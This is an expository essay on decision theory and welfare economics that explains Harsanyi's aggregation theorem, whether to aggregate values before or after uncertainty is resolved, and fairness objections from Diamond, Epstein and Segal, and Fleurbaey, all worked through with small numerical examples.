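# Combining several values under uncertainty: before or after the outcome is known

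## Weighted sums, and aggregating before or after uncertainty is resolved

Many choices have to serve several sets of values at once. A government acts for citizens who want different things. A person deciding where to live may care about earning well and being near friends, which may favor different cities. Economists and philosophers study how to combine several rankings of the options into one, and the early work mostly left uncertainty aside. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, observe that the classic results on social welfare, including Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings, assume that people know what each option will bring.

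When an option's outcome is uncertain, several sets of values can be combined in two orders. One can evaluate the option under each set of values and then combine the evaluations, or first combine the values assigned to each possible outcome and then apply the probabilities. The two procedures often agree, but under some conditions they lead to different choices, and then it is not obvious which to trust.

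A "component" is anything whose values enter the combination, such as a person, a client, one part of a mind, or one of several values held by a single agent. The "whole" is the agent, group or planner whose preferences result from the combination.

### One field, two owners

Suppose Mara and Jonas own a field together and must sow either beans or barley before they know whether the season will be wet or dry. Mara and Jonas are the components, and their partnership is the whole. A state is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out, so there are two states here, wet and dry. A prospect is an option together with the outcome it gives in each state. The table shows each owner's utility for each outcome, which is a number measuring how much they want it.

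| | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's utility from beans | 12 | 4 |
| Jonas's utility from beans | 2 | 10 |
| Mara's utility from barley | 4 | 8 |
| Jonas's utility from barley | 8 | 4 |

Suppose both owners put the chance of a wet season at one in four. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of its utilities in each state, weighted by probability. For Mara, beans have an expected utility of ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 4 = 6 and barley has 7, so Mara prefers barley. For Jonas, beans have an expected utility of 8 and barley has 5, so Jonas prefers beans.

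In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave these seemingly arbitrary numbers a foundation. They started from lotteries, which attach a known probability to each outcome, as a roulette wheel does. The probabilities are part of the option's description, so everyone uses the same ones. An agent's preferences among lotteries must satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into two others, with the same probability, does not change which of the two the agent prefers (independence). If one lottery is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). If the axioms hold, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected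 utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the construction with fruit. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, you can give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. Suppose a lottery gives you either a banana or a coconut. The utility of a strawberry is the probability of the banana at which you would be indifferent between that lottery and the strawberry. Different endpoints would give different numbers but represent the same preferences, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change how the agent ranks lotteries.

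The weather has no roulette wheel behind it, and Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 covers cases of that kind. Savage's agent ranks prospects, which link states to consequences and contain no probabilities at all. If the ranking satisfies seven axioms, Savage proved, the agent chooses as if maximising

V(g) = q(s₁)V(x₁) + … + q(sₖ)V(xₖ),

where xⱼ is the consequence that prospect g gives in state sⱼ, V is a utility function and q is a probability distribution. The ranking fixes q uniquely, and fixes V except for its unit and its zero point. This average is the agent's subjective expected utility, and q stands for the agent's beliefs. The central axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two prospects have the same consequence in some state, that state cannot affect the choice between them. Savage also assumed state independence, under which an agent ranks consequences the same way whichever state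 occurs. Mongin and Pivato find this restrictive, since an observer might stop caring about the distribution of income in a state where the greenhouse effect has nearly destroyed life on earth. But without it the ranking no longer fixes a unique q, and then nothing justifies reading q as belief. Economists treat Savage's setting as the standard one, and in it different agents typically have different probabilities.

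Statewise dominance is a much weaker requirement than Savage's axioms, and many theories that reject expected utility keep it. It requires that if one prospect has a better outcome than another in every state, it is the better prospect. For example, a crop that did better than beans in both wet and dry seasons would be the better crop, whatever the odds of rain.

### Two orders and two Pareto principles

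In ex ante aggregation, Mara and Jonas each work out an expected utility for each crop, and the partnership then combines their two figures. In ex post aggregation, the partnership first combines Mara's and Jonas's utilities into one number for each kind of season, then averages those numbers over the seasons using a single set of probabilities.

Each order has its own version of the Pareto principle, the idea that a group should follow its members where they agree. Under *ex ante Pareto*, one prospect must rank above another overall if its expected value is at least as high for every component and higher for some component. *Ex post Pareto* applies the same requirement only to outcomes, after the uncertainty is resolved.

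As a third option, a neighbour offers to rent the field for a fee worth 5 to each owner, whether the season is wet or dry. Mara expects 6 from beans and Jonas expects 8, so both prefer beans to the rent, and ex ante Pareto requires the partnership to sow beans. Ex post Pareto does not require this, because the two owners don't agree in either state. Jonas would do better with the rent in a wet season (5 against 2), and Mara would do better with it in a dry one (5 against 4).

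Ex ante Pareto is the stronger principle. A certain outcome is a prospect that gives the same thing in every state, so anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto for all prospects also accepts ex post Pareto. Welfare economists usually pair each principle with a standard of rationality. In Mongin and Pivato's account, the ex ante criterion combines ex ante Pareto with subjective expected utility for the components, while the ex post criterion combines ex post Pareto with subjective expected utility for the whole.

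Neither principle helps with the original choice between beans and barley, because the owners disagree about it both before and after the rain. The partnership needs some way to weigh one owner's gain against the other's loss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that very little freedom remains in how to make that trade. In its modern form the theorem has three premises:

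1. Each component's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The preferences of the whole satisfy them too.
3. The whole obeys ex ante Pareto.

It follows that, for any choice of utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the components and W for the whole, there are positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

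The whole must maximise a weighted sum of the utilities. Multiplying them together, or considering only the lowest one, would mean giving up a premise.

Harsanyi's main version used a weaker third premise, Pareto indifference, under which the whole is indifferent between two lotteries if all its components are. This premise is enough to derive the formula, but it allows zero or negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers it for this reason. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, a group might reasonably want the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

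Why should such mild premises force addition? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics, and it carries over to Mara and Jonas. Let each of them have a worst outcome with utility 0. Some better outcome is worth m to Mara, and another is worth j to Jonas. Now compare two coin flips. With the first coin, heads gives both owners their good outcome and tails gives both the worst. With the second coin, heads gives only Mara the good outcome and tails gives only Jonas his. Mara has a one-half chance of m under either coin, and Jonas has a one-half chance of j, so each is indifferent between the coins. By Pareto the partnership must be indifferent as well. The partnership also evaluates lotteries by expected utility, so

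½W(m, j) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(m, 0) + ½W(0, j).

If we set W(0, 0) = 0, this becomes W(m, j) = W(m, 0) + W(0, j). When only Mara's outcome varies, the partnership must rank lotteries exactly as Mara does, and two expected-utility scales that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in unit and zero point. Here the zero points match, so W(m, 0) is a fixed multiple of m. By the same argument, W(0, j) is a fixed multiple of j.

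The argument depends mostly on the comparison of the coins. Someone who accepts the premises may not care whether good fortune comes to both owners together or to only one of them. Readers who do care will want to reject that comparison.

The proof assumes free recombination, meaning that any outcome for Mara can go with any outcome for Jonas. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi also relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992. They add that the original theorem holds without it, though the proof then needs some linear algebra. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a short proof of this kind for a finite number of outcomes. It treats each utility function as a vector with one number per outcome. If the whole's vector is not a combination of the components' vectors and a constant vector, then part of it points in a direction at right angles to all of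 them. Starting from a lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, a slight shift of the probabilities in that direction changes the whole's expected utility but no component's, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

The result is also fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a whole violates the Pareto principles only by a bounded amount, its utility function still lies within a bounded distance of a weighted sum. For example, a partnership that slightly misjudges what its members agree on still has a utility function close to a weighted sum of theirs.

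### What the weights mean

The theorem does not determine the weights, which depend on the scales used for each person's utilities. Doubling all of Mara's utilities and halving her weight leaves every decision the same. A weight of 1 for Mara and 2 for Jonas therefore does not necessarily mean that the partnership favours Jonas, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has settled how the two scales compare.

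*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) settles the weights by convention. It adds axioms to Harsanyi's theorem under which each component's worst alternative counts as 0 and its best as 1, and the whole is the sum of these values. Over the four harvests in the table, Mara's utilities run from 4 to 12 and Jonas's from 2 to 10. Both ranges are 8 units wide, so a unit counts equally on either scale. But suppose the alternatives also include losing the field, which has utility −28 for Mara and which Jonas would hardly mind. Mara's range is then 40 units while Jonas's is still 8, so a unit on Mara's scale counts for a fifth of a unit on Jonas's. The paper has two theorems that differ in which alternatives set the range. One uses those that are currently feasible, and the other uses all that are possible in the setting. Neither choice looks obviously right.

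The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a deeper worry about what the numbers measure. Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only represents choices among lotteries, and nothing in the axioms makes it a measure of well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, maximising the sum of utilities would favour two people with 5 units of well-being each over one with 10 and one with none, though a utilitarian would be indifferent. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "amounts" of well-being had no precise meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to define them by utility. The dispute affects whether the theorem supports utilitarianism but has little bearing on the order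 of aggregation, since the arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers measure.

### When the order makes no difference

The next table adds the weighted totals, using weights of 1 for Mara and 2 for Jonas. The shared probability of a wet season is still one in four.

| | Wet (¼) | Dry (¾) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans: Mara | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Beans: Jonas | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| **Beans: Mara + 2 × Jonas** | 16 | 24 | **22** |
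| Barley: Mara | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Barley: Jonas | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| **Barley: Mara + 2 × Jonas** | 20 | 16 | **17** |

Ex ante, the partnership goes down the last column. Beans come to 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 and barley to 7 + 2 × 5 = 17. Ex post, it goes along the rows of totals, and gets ¼ × 16 + ¾ × 24 = 22 for beans and ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 16 = 17 for barley. The partnership sows beans either way. This is no accident of the numbers. Both averaging and weighted adding consist of multiplying by fixed numbers and summing, and sums can go in any order:

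Σᵢ aᵢ Σₛ p(s)uᵢ(s) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ(s).

Here i runs over the components, s runs over the states, and uᵢ(s) is what the prospect is worth to component i in state s. The left side is the weighted sum of expectations, and the right side is the expectation of the weighted sum. Because p(s) is the same for every component, it can move outside the inner sum.

The equality can fail in two ways. First, the combination may not be linear in the utilities. Suppose the owners' scales are comparable and the partnership cares only about whichever owner does worse. Ex ante, beans score 6 (the lower of 6 and 8) and barley scores 5, so the partnership sows beans. Ex post, the lower utility from beans is 2 in a wet season and 4 in a dry one, which averages 3.5. The lower utility from barley is 4 in both seasons, so the partnership sows barley, even though the utilities and probabilities are the same as before.

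In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Roger Myerson (1981) studied rules that pick one division of utility from a set of feasible divisions. He proved that any such rule that is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian. The linearity condition can naturally be read as requiring the rule to give the same result whether it is applied before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Anyone who wants both this and Pareto optimality is therefore committed to a weighted sum. Pitis points out that one can rank options by another formula, such as a sum of square roots of utilities, but then the components' numbers and the whole's number cannot all be expected-utility scales, so at least one agent is not maximising expected utility on its scale.

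The equality also fails if the components' expectations are calculated with different probabilities. Suppose Mara believes that a wet season has a chance of three in four, while Jonas still puts it at one in four. Mara now expects 10 from beans, and the weighted sum of expectations is 10 + 2 × 8 = 26. But the weighted total for beans is 16 in a wet season and 24 in a dry one, so no probability of rain gives an average of 26. The sum is too high for either season because Mara's expectation gives more weight to the wet season and Jonas's gives more to the dry one. Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. Harsanyi's theorem avoids it by working with lotteries, whose probabilities are the same for everybody.

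### Components that are not people

The premises of Harsanyi's theorem concern only preference relations over lotteries, so the theorem holds for any collection of things that can be assigned such relations, whether or not they are people. Pitis applies it to "a single individual's competing interests" as well as to the several people whom an artificial agent might serve, and works through a case of procrastination. An agent values play at 0.5 per day and work at 0.3 per day. Each day of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00. Playing today and working from tomorrow on is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20, which makes it the best plan. The same calculation gives the same result the next day, so the agent plays again, and ends up playing forever, for a value of 1.00. Each value is consistent over time by itself, and the agent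 adds them as Harsanyi's theorem prescribes, but it still cannot keep to its plan. Pitis proves that when components may discount the future at different rates, their aggregate cannot in general satisfy the expected-utility axioms, Pareto indifference and consistency over time all at once.

Shared probabilities are easier to secure for a single agent, which can evaluate all its values using its own beliefs about the world. Pitis suggests the same approach for groups, but cautions that the preferences then ascribed to people may differ from their actual ones. Other premises are harder to secure. Mara's choices between lotteries can reveal her attitude to risk, but there are no such choices to observe for a love of music, so whoever applies the theorem to it has to stipulate how much risk is worth taking for more music. Hänni lists a person's future selves, rival moral theories and virtues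 among the possible components, but warns that it is far from clear how, or whether, the theorem applies to some of them. It is doubtful, for instance, that a duty-based ethics amounts to a ranking of lotteries over ways the universe could go. Hänni also suspects that a human mind has some preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its parts. Pareto indifference could fail for such a mind, because it might care about a difference to which all its parts are indifferent.

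For subagents, or for the values of one agent, the theorem shows that if the parts and the whole all have expected-utility preferences over the same lotteries, and the whole is indifferent whenever all the parts are, then the whole maximises a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. Jonas plausibly has a claim to a fair share, but whether a taste for play could have one is a moral question that the theorem doesn't address.

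## The objection that a weighted sum ignores fair chances

People often draw lots for something they cannot divide, and many would call that fairer than simply giving it to someone. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this idea to object to Harsanyi's theorem. In his example, two components, A and B, have equal claims to one indivisible good. Having it is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. The two states are heads and tails on the toss of a fair coin. Prospect f gives the good to A on heads and to B on tails. Prospect u gives it to A either way.

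| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| f: A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| f: B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| u: A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u: B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the total is 1 in every state under both prospects, so a weighted sum ranks f and u as equal. Diamond thought f was better because it gives B a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato trace the example, or similar ones, to papers by Robert Strotz from 1958 and 1961, but it was Diamond who used it against Harsanyi.

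Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A and B have equal claims, so the whole is indifferent between the outcome (1, 0), where A has the good, and the outcome (0, 1), where B has it.
2. The whole satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
3. The whole ranks f above u.

They cannot all hold. Mixing (1, 0) half and half with itself gives u, and mixing it half and half with (0, 1) gives f. By the independence axiom, replacing one part of a mixture with something equally good does not change the mixture's rank. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, f and u must rank equal. Diamond kept the equal claims and the preference for f, and concluded that the whole should not maximise expected utility.

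This argument does not depend on weighted sums. A whole computed by multiplying the utilities together, or by taking only the utility of the worse-off component, would run into the same trouble if it treated A and B alike and then took expected values. Unequal weights don't help, because no expected-utility maximiser can rank a toss above both of the options it is a toss between. If A counts for more, u beats f, and if B counts for more, giving the good to B for certain beats f. Ex ante Pareto does not rank u against f, since A expects more from u and B expects more from f.

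So one can agree with Diamond and still keep ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey calls this position "ex-ante egalitarianism" in *Assessing risky social situations*. Its followers care about inequality between the components' expected utilities, and drop the requirement that the whole maximise an expected utility of its own.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with the same preference, whom he considers rational. She has one treat and two children, and she would be equally happy to see either child get it, yet she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright.

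The intuition in favour of a lottery may have more than one source. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality and oppression. Only the first reason supports Diamond. If a lottery prevents favouritism, it leads to better outcomes, and an expected-utility maximiser can value it for that. The mother is a clearer case because by assumption she has no favourite.

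### A rule that favours the toss

Epstein and Segal worked out what a whole with Diamond's preference could look like. In their theory the components still maximise expected utility and the whole still obeys ex ante Pareto, along with continuity. Two further axioms replace independence:

- *Preference for randomization*: if the whole is indifferent between two prospects, but some component strictly prefers one of them and another component strictly prefers the other, then a fair toss between the prospects is strictly better than either.
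- *Mixture symmetry*: if the whole is indifferent between two prospects, it does not matter which of them gets the larger probability in a mixture. A toss with odds of ⅓ and ⅔ is as good as one with odds of ⅔ and ⅓.

Mixture symmetry is weaker than independence, under which all these tosses would rank equally with the prospects themselves. Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by arguing that if the whole is indifferent between two prospects, it has judged the competing claims to be balanced, and favouring one side in the toss would contradict that judgment.

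They proved that preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when the whole ranks prospects by a quadratic function of the components' expected utilities. For two components its general form is

W = αU_A + βU_B + γU_A² + δU_B² + εU_AU_B,

with constants that make W increase in each expected utility and make it strictly quasi-concave, which means that the midpoint between two different but equally ranked pairs of expected utilities always ranks higher than they do. One version that treats the components alike is

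W = λ(U_A² + U_B²) + 2U_AU_B,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 the formula would become (U_A + U_B)², which ranks prospects just as the plain sum does. Taking λ = ½, Diamond's prospects score as follows:

- f: ½ × (¼ + ¼) + 2 × ¼ = 0.75
- u: ½ × (1 + 0) + 2 × 0 = 0.5

A biased coin that gives one component a chance of ⅓ and the other ⅔ scores about 0.72, whichever component it favours. With this λ, the rule equals 3 × (m² − v/3), where m is the average of the two expected utilities and v is their variance. Both prospects have an average of ½, so u scores lower only because of the spread between its expected utilities.

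These numbers depend on comparing how well off A and B are. Suppose B has a utility of 1 without the good and 2 with it. The plain sum still ranks f and u equally, but the quadratic rule now ranks u higher, by 3 to 2.75, because giving the good to A makes A as well off as B. Mongin and Pivato credit Amartya Sen with noticing that Diamond's objection requires comparing utility levels, whereas adding utilities requires comparing only gains and losses.

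### Worse in every state

A preference for f also conflicts with statewise dominance. On heads, f and u have the same outcome. On tails, B has the good under f and A has it under u, and the whole is indifferent between those outcomes. So f does no better than u in either state.

This becomes an outright violation if tossing the coin uses up a tenth of the good, so that the winner gets 0.9. On heads, u is better because A gets 1 rather than 0.9. On tails, u is also better, since A having 1 is as good as B having 1, which is better than B having 0.9. Yet the quadratic rule with λ = ½ still favours the toss, with a score of 0.75 × 0.9² ≈ 0.61 against 0.5 for u. It would favour the toss until the loss reached about 18 per cent of the good.

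This is a serious drawback, since decision theorists find statewise dominance compelling, according to Mongin and Pivato. Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless defend the preference for f in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. In their view, a decision maker who is indifferent about which person ends up with the good may still reasonably care how the chances of getting it are spread between them, which a table of final outcomes leaves out. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as certainty of getting it, and giving two people a 50% chance each is better than giving one person certainty.

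### Why not toss again?

Suppose the mother tosses her coin and it lands heads, so the treat should go to child A. She still has the coin and still doesn't mind which child gets the treat. Before the toss, she preferred tossing to giving it to A. By the same preference, it seems she should now toss again, and again after that, so that neither child ever gets the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe a planner who can either give a good to R outright or toss a coin between B and G, with a small loss to whoever wins. The planner prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, there are no chances left to spread, so the planner would rather give the good to R and avoid the loss. A planner who foresees this will give the good to R at the start, despite preferring to toss the coin and keep to its outcome. Yet people do toss coins to treat each other fairly, and they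 mostly stick to the result.

Machina's answer is that a risk somebody has already borne still counts after the uncertainty is gone. Child B had a real chance of the treat and lost. Epstein and Segal turn this into a procedure. After heads, the whole scores each remaining option together with what would have happened on tails, when B would have received the good. With λ = ½ the options compare like this:

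| Option after heads | A's overall chance | B's overall chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to A, as planned | ½ | ½ | 0.75 |
| Toss again | ¼ | ¾ | 0.69 |
| Give the good to B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Following the coin is best. A second toss would let A win only after two heads, and Bradley and Stefánsson reject it for the same reason.

The procedure also affects choices that don't involve a coin. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, there is one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whichever of two people gets it. There are also two units of money. One unit is worth 2 to either person, and both together are worth 3. The whole ranks prospects by multiplying the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss for health and split the money evenly, which scores 7 × 7 = 49. Suppose the first person wins the toss, and call the winner's utility u₁ and the loser's u₂.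 If the whole applied the product afresh, it would give all the money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If it takes account of the toss, it should instead maximise u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which is 172 for the even split and 156 for giving all the money to the loser. The winner's utility is multiplied by 12 and the loser's by 2 because the other result of the toss would have left the winner with 2 and the loser with 12.

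Counting past risks violates the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen, which decision theorists call consequentialism. Suppose two mothers have identical children, treats and coins, but one tossed her coin a minute ago and the other hasn't tossed. If past risks count, the first must hand over the treat and the second should toss, even though both have the same options. It is also unclear how far back to look. If A also won a treat last week, that toss may count too. Epstein and Segal's formula fixes how the weights change after each piece of luck, but the theory doesn't determine when to start counting or what the weights are at that point.

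Bradley and Stefánsson also accept the odd consequence that the mother has a reason to turn down free information. She has to avoid learning how the coin landed until she has decided which child gets the treat on heads, because otherwise the toss can't give both children a chance. They don't think this is irrational, since knowing the result early would defeat the purpose of tossing.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

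The problem may lie in how Diamond described the outcomes. A getting the good after a fair toss is arguably a different outcome from A simply getting it, and a better one because of the toss. If so, f has a better outcome than u in both states, so statewise dominance favours f, and preferring f is consistent with expected utility theory. The philosopher John Broome argued this way in 1991, expanding outcomes to include the means of allocation. This approach also deals with the repeated toss, since ignoring the coin's result would destroy the fairness that made f attractive.

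Whether Harsanyi's weighted sum also survives depends on who benefits from the fairness. Suppose a fair toss is worth 0.1 to each person, win or lose. Then f gives utilities of 1.1 and 0.1 in some order, which add up to 1.2, while u still gives 1. A weighted sum of these utilities ranks f first, as Diamond wanted. But suppose instead that neither A nor B minds how the good was allocated, and that fairness is good without being good for anyone. Then "A gets the good after a fair toss" ranks higher overall than "A simply gets the good", although A and B are both indifferent between them. This violates Pareto indifference, so the overall ranking can't be a weighted sum of their utilities.

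Redescription has other problems. Harsanyi's axioms require the whole to rank every lottery over outcomes, including one that delivers "A wins a fair toss" with certainty. Nobody could run such a lottery, because a toss that A is certain to win isn't fair. And if there are no limits on what can be added to an outcome's description, almost any pattern of choice can be made to fit expected utility, so the axioms no longer rule much out. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe outcomes or abandon statewise dominance, but they think it is rationally permissible either way to care how chances are spread.

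### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered Diamond in a 1975 paper, asking in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He argued that someone who chooses for a society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, which include expected utility. Sen replied that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests whether rationality demands expected utility from someone who is dividing goods among people. Sen seems right, but this only means that Harsanyi cannot settle the matter by citing the axioms.

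Harsanyi also denied that u is as unfair as it looks. His argument draws on his thought experiment of an impartial observer, who ranks policies without knowing which member of society they will be. On this view, each of us had the same chance of being A before birth, so B has already had a fair chance at the good. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

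Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, identified what this reply takes for granted. Their observer faces an identity lottery, which settles who the observer will be, while the people in the society face outcome lotteries, which settle what happens to them. Harsanyi treats the two as interchangeable. Grant and colleagues instead applied the independence axiom to each agent only for the lotteries that agent faces. For an observer who is equally likely to be A or B, the result is a value of

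½φ_A(U_A) + ½φ_B(U_B),

where φ_A and φ_B are increasing functions. If both are square roots, u scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and f scores √½ ≈ 0.71. These functions are concave exactly when the observer prefers real life chances to accidents of birth. If the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, the formula collapses into Harsanyi's weighted sum and fairness drops out. This doesn't prove Harsanyi wrong, but it shows that the reply works only for people who already think an imaginary chance of having been A makes up for having no actual chance. It is hard to see what B gains from the imaginary one.

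Harsanyi also asked whether, if random allocation promotes fairness, a government should use genetic engineering to reshuffle everybody's genes at random. Most people would say that this is no improvement. Epstein and Segal agree, because nature has already distributed genes at random. Sen pointed out that the example is a bigger problem for utilitarians, who would have to be indifferent to the reshuffle. Epstein and Segal add a case in which surgeons can swap organs between people without risk or cost. A utilitarian would be indifferent between leaving a patient with a failed organ and forcing a randomly selected person to swap organs with the patient.

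But if nature's tosses count, it is unclear when anyone needs to toss a coin. Epstein and Segal imagine a society that must draft one of two people who differ only in eye color, one green and the other blue. A rule of drafting the green-eyed person gave both an equal chance if chances are counted from before birth, but it singles that person out if chances are counted from today. The axioms call for a toss only if the whole is indifferent about which of the two to draft, and the theory does not determine whether it is, so Harsanyi's question remains partly unanswered.

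Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* lists a blunter objection of Harsanyi's, that lotteries do not produce equal allocations because one person ends up with the good and the other with nothing. The quadratic rule does not account for this final inequality. It gives f a score of 0.75, the same as a prospect that guarantees A and B a utility of ½ each, although only the guaranteed prospect leaves them equal after the coin has landed.

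## The objection that unanimous expectations can make outcomes more unequal

Ex post egalitarians object to the inequality that remains after even a fair lottery. They judge the distribution of utility in each state, counting inequality against it, and then average those judgments, weighted by the probabilities of the states. This method can maximise expected utility and obey statewise dominance, both of which Diamond's preference rules out, but it conflicts with ex ante Pareto, which Diamond's preference can satisfy.

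Mongin and Pivato illustrate the conflict with two components, A and B, two equally likely states, and two prospects, m and m′.

| | State 1 (½) | State 2 (½) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| m: A | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| m: B | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| **m: sum of square roots** | 12 | 12 | **12** |
| m′: A | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| m′: B | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |
| **m′: sum of square roots** | 13 | 13 | **13** |

Both components expect more utility from m than from m′, so ex ante Pareto requires the whole to choose m. But suppose the whole measures the goodness of an outcome by adding the square roots of the components' utilities, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to the component that has less. Whichever state occurs, m scores √9 + √81 = 12 and m′ scores √25 + √64 = 13, so the whole will judge the outcome of m′ to be better.

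Everyone uses the same probabilities here, and the utilities already reflect each component's attitude to risk, so neither explains the conflict. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, proved that the conflict arises for every continuous rule that treats the components alike and favours a more equal division of the same total, not only for the sum of square roots. Their proof starts from any unequal distribution and makes every reshuffling of it equally likely. Starting from (9, 81) gives m, in which each component expects 45. Suppose instead that both components get 45 for certain. This has the same total as either outcome of m, without the inequality, so the rule must rank it above m. By continuity, the rule must still do so if both get very slightly less than 45, although both then expect less than they would from m. Under the sum of square roots, the loss can be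 almost 9 each, because any guaranteed amount above 36 each ranks above m.

### The same choice in every state

Fleurbaey defends the choice of m′ by imagining an omniscient being who shares the whole's preferences about outcomes and knows the true state. This being would choose m′ in both state 1 and state 2. The whole doesn't know the state, but it can work out what the being would choose, and Fleurbaey thinks it should choose the same.

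In his example, climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, well-being is distributed much worse than it would be without climate change. Under an ex ante egalitarian rule, the change is harmless if nobody's expected utility falls, even though each scenario is a catastrophe under the same rule.

The argument depends on the moral premise that (25, 64) is better than (9, 81) when nothing is uncertain, even though its total is 89 rather than 90. Someone who cares only about totals will reject this premise, so the conflict doesn't arise for them. The argument also assumes statewise dominance, and that the utilities describe everything that matters about an outcome. Diamond's supporters deny that these last two assumptions can both be right, so they can resist the argument.

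A defender of ex ante Pareto can object that m′ makes every component worse off by its own estimate. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, examine this defence through a medical case. Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The other would preserve one boy's excellent vision (utility 1) and leave the other boy severely impaired (0.65), with equal chances for each. The risky medicine therefore gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825. If Teresa gives it, she can tell each boy that she weighed his chances from his point of view alone, as his guardian would have, and chose it for his sake.

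Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that this imagined guardian is a poor one, because the guardian doesn't know what will happen to the child. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky boy, or could easily find out, she couldn't justify the risky medicine to him by saying that his uninformed guardian approved of it. So she should want to hear from fully informed guardians. She has none to ask, but she knows that one of them would object to the risky medicine and that she would side with that guardian, because she gives extra weight to the worse-off boy.

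The reply is weaker than it looks. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument doesn't count against the risky medicine if Adam is the only patient, although Adam's guardian would be just as ignorant. Ignorance alone, then, doesn't disqualify a preference. The two cases differ because having two patients lets Teresa predict what she would choose if she knew the state, which she cannot do with one. From there, the argument rests mostly on dominance. People who feel surer of unanimity than of dominance can still reverse the argument and reject dominance.

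Adler and Sanchirico answer the unanimity objection more directly. Each component's ranking depends only on its own prospects, while the overall ranking also depends on distribution, so it is no surprise that they disagree. Everybody expects to lose by the equality, but it arguably benefits whoever ends up worse off, who has 25 under m′ and would have had 9 under m.

### Exceptions, and a problem with names

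Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that a fair chance might count as part of the outcome, as Broome proposed. Teresa could then prefer the risky medicine even with full information, and their principle would permit it.

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) earlier doubted that chances add anything. He imagines a device that picks a winner and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial evaluator doesn't care which name it is, so making the name unreadable should change nothing. He argues that a tossed coin is such a device, because the conditions of the toss already determine the winner. Diamond's supporters would object to the first step, since they think it matters whether someone was always going to win. Fleurbaey partly agrees, conceding that the coin is clearly better than picking the niece of the king's butler and that his comparison works only if an impartial process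 chose the name.

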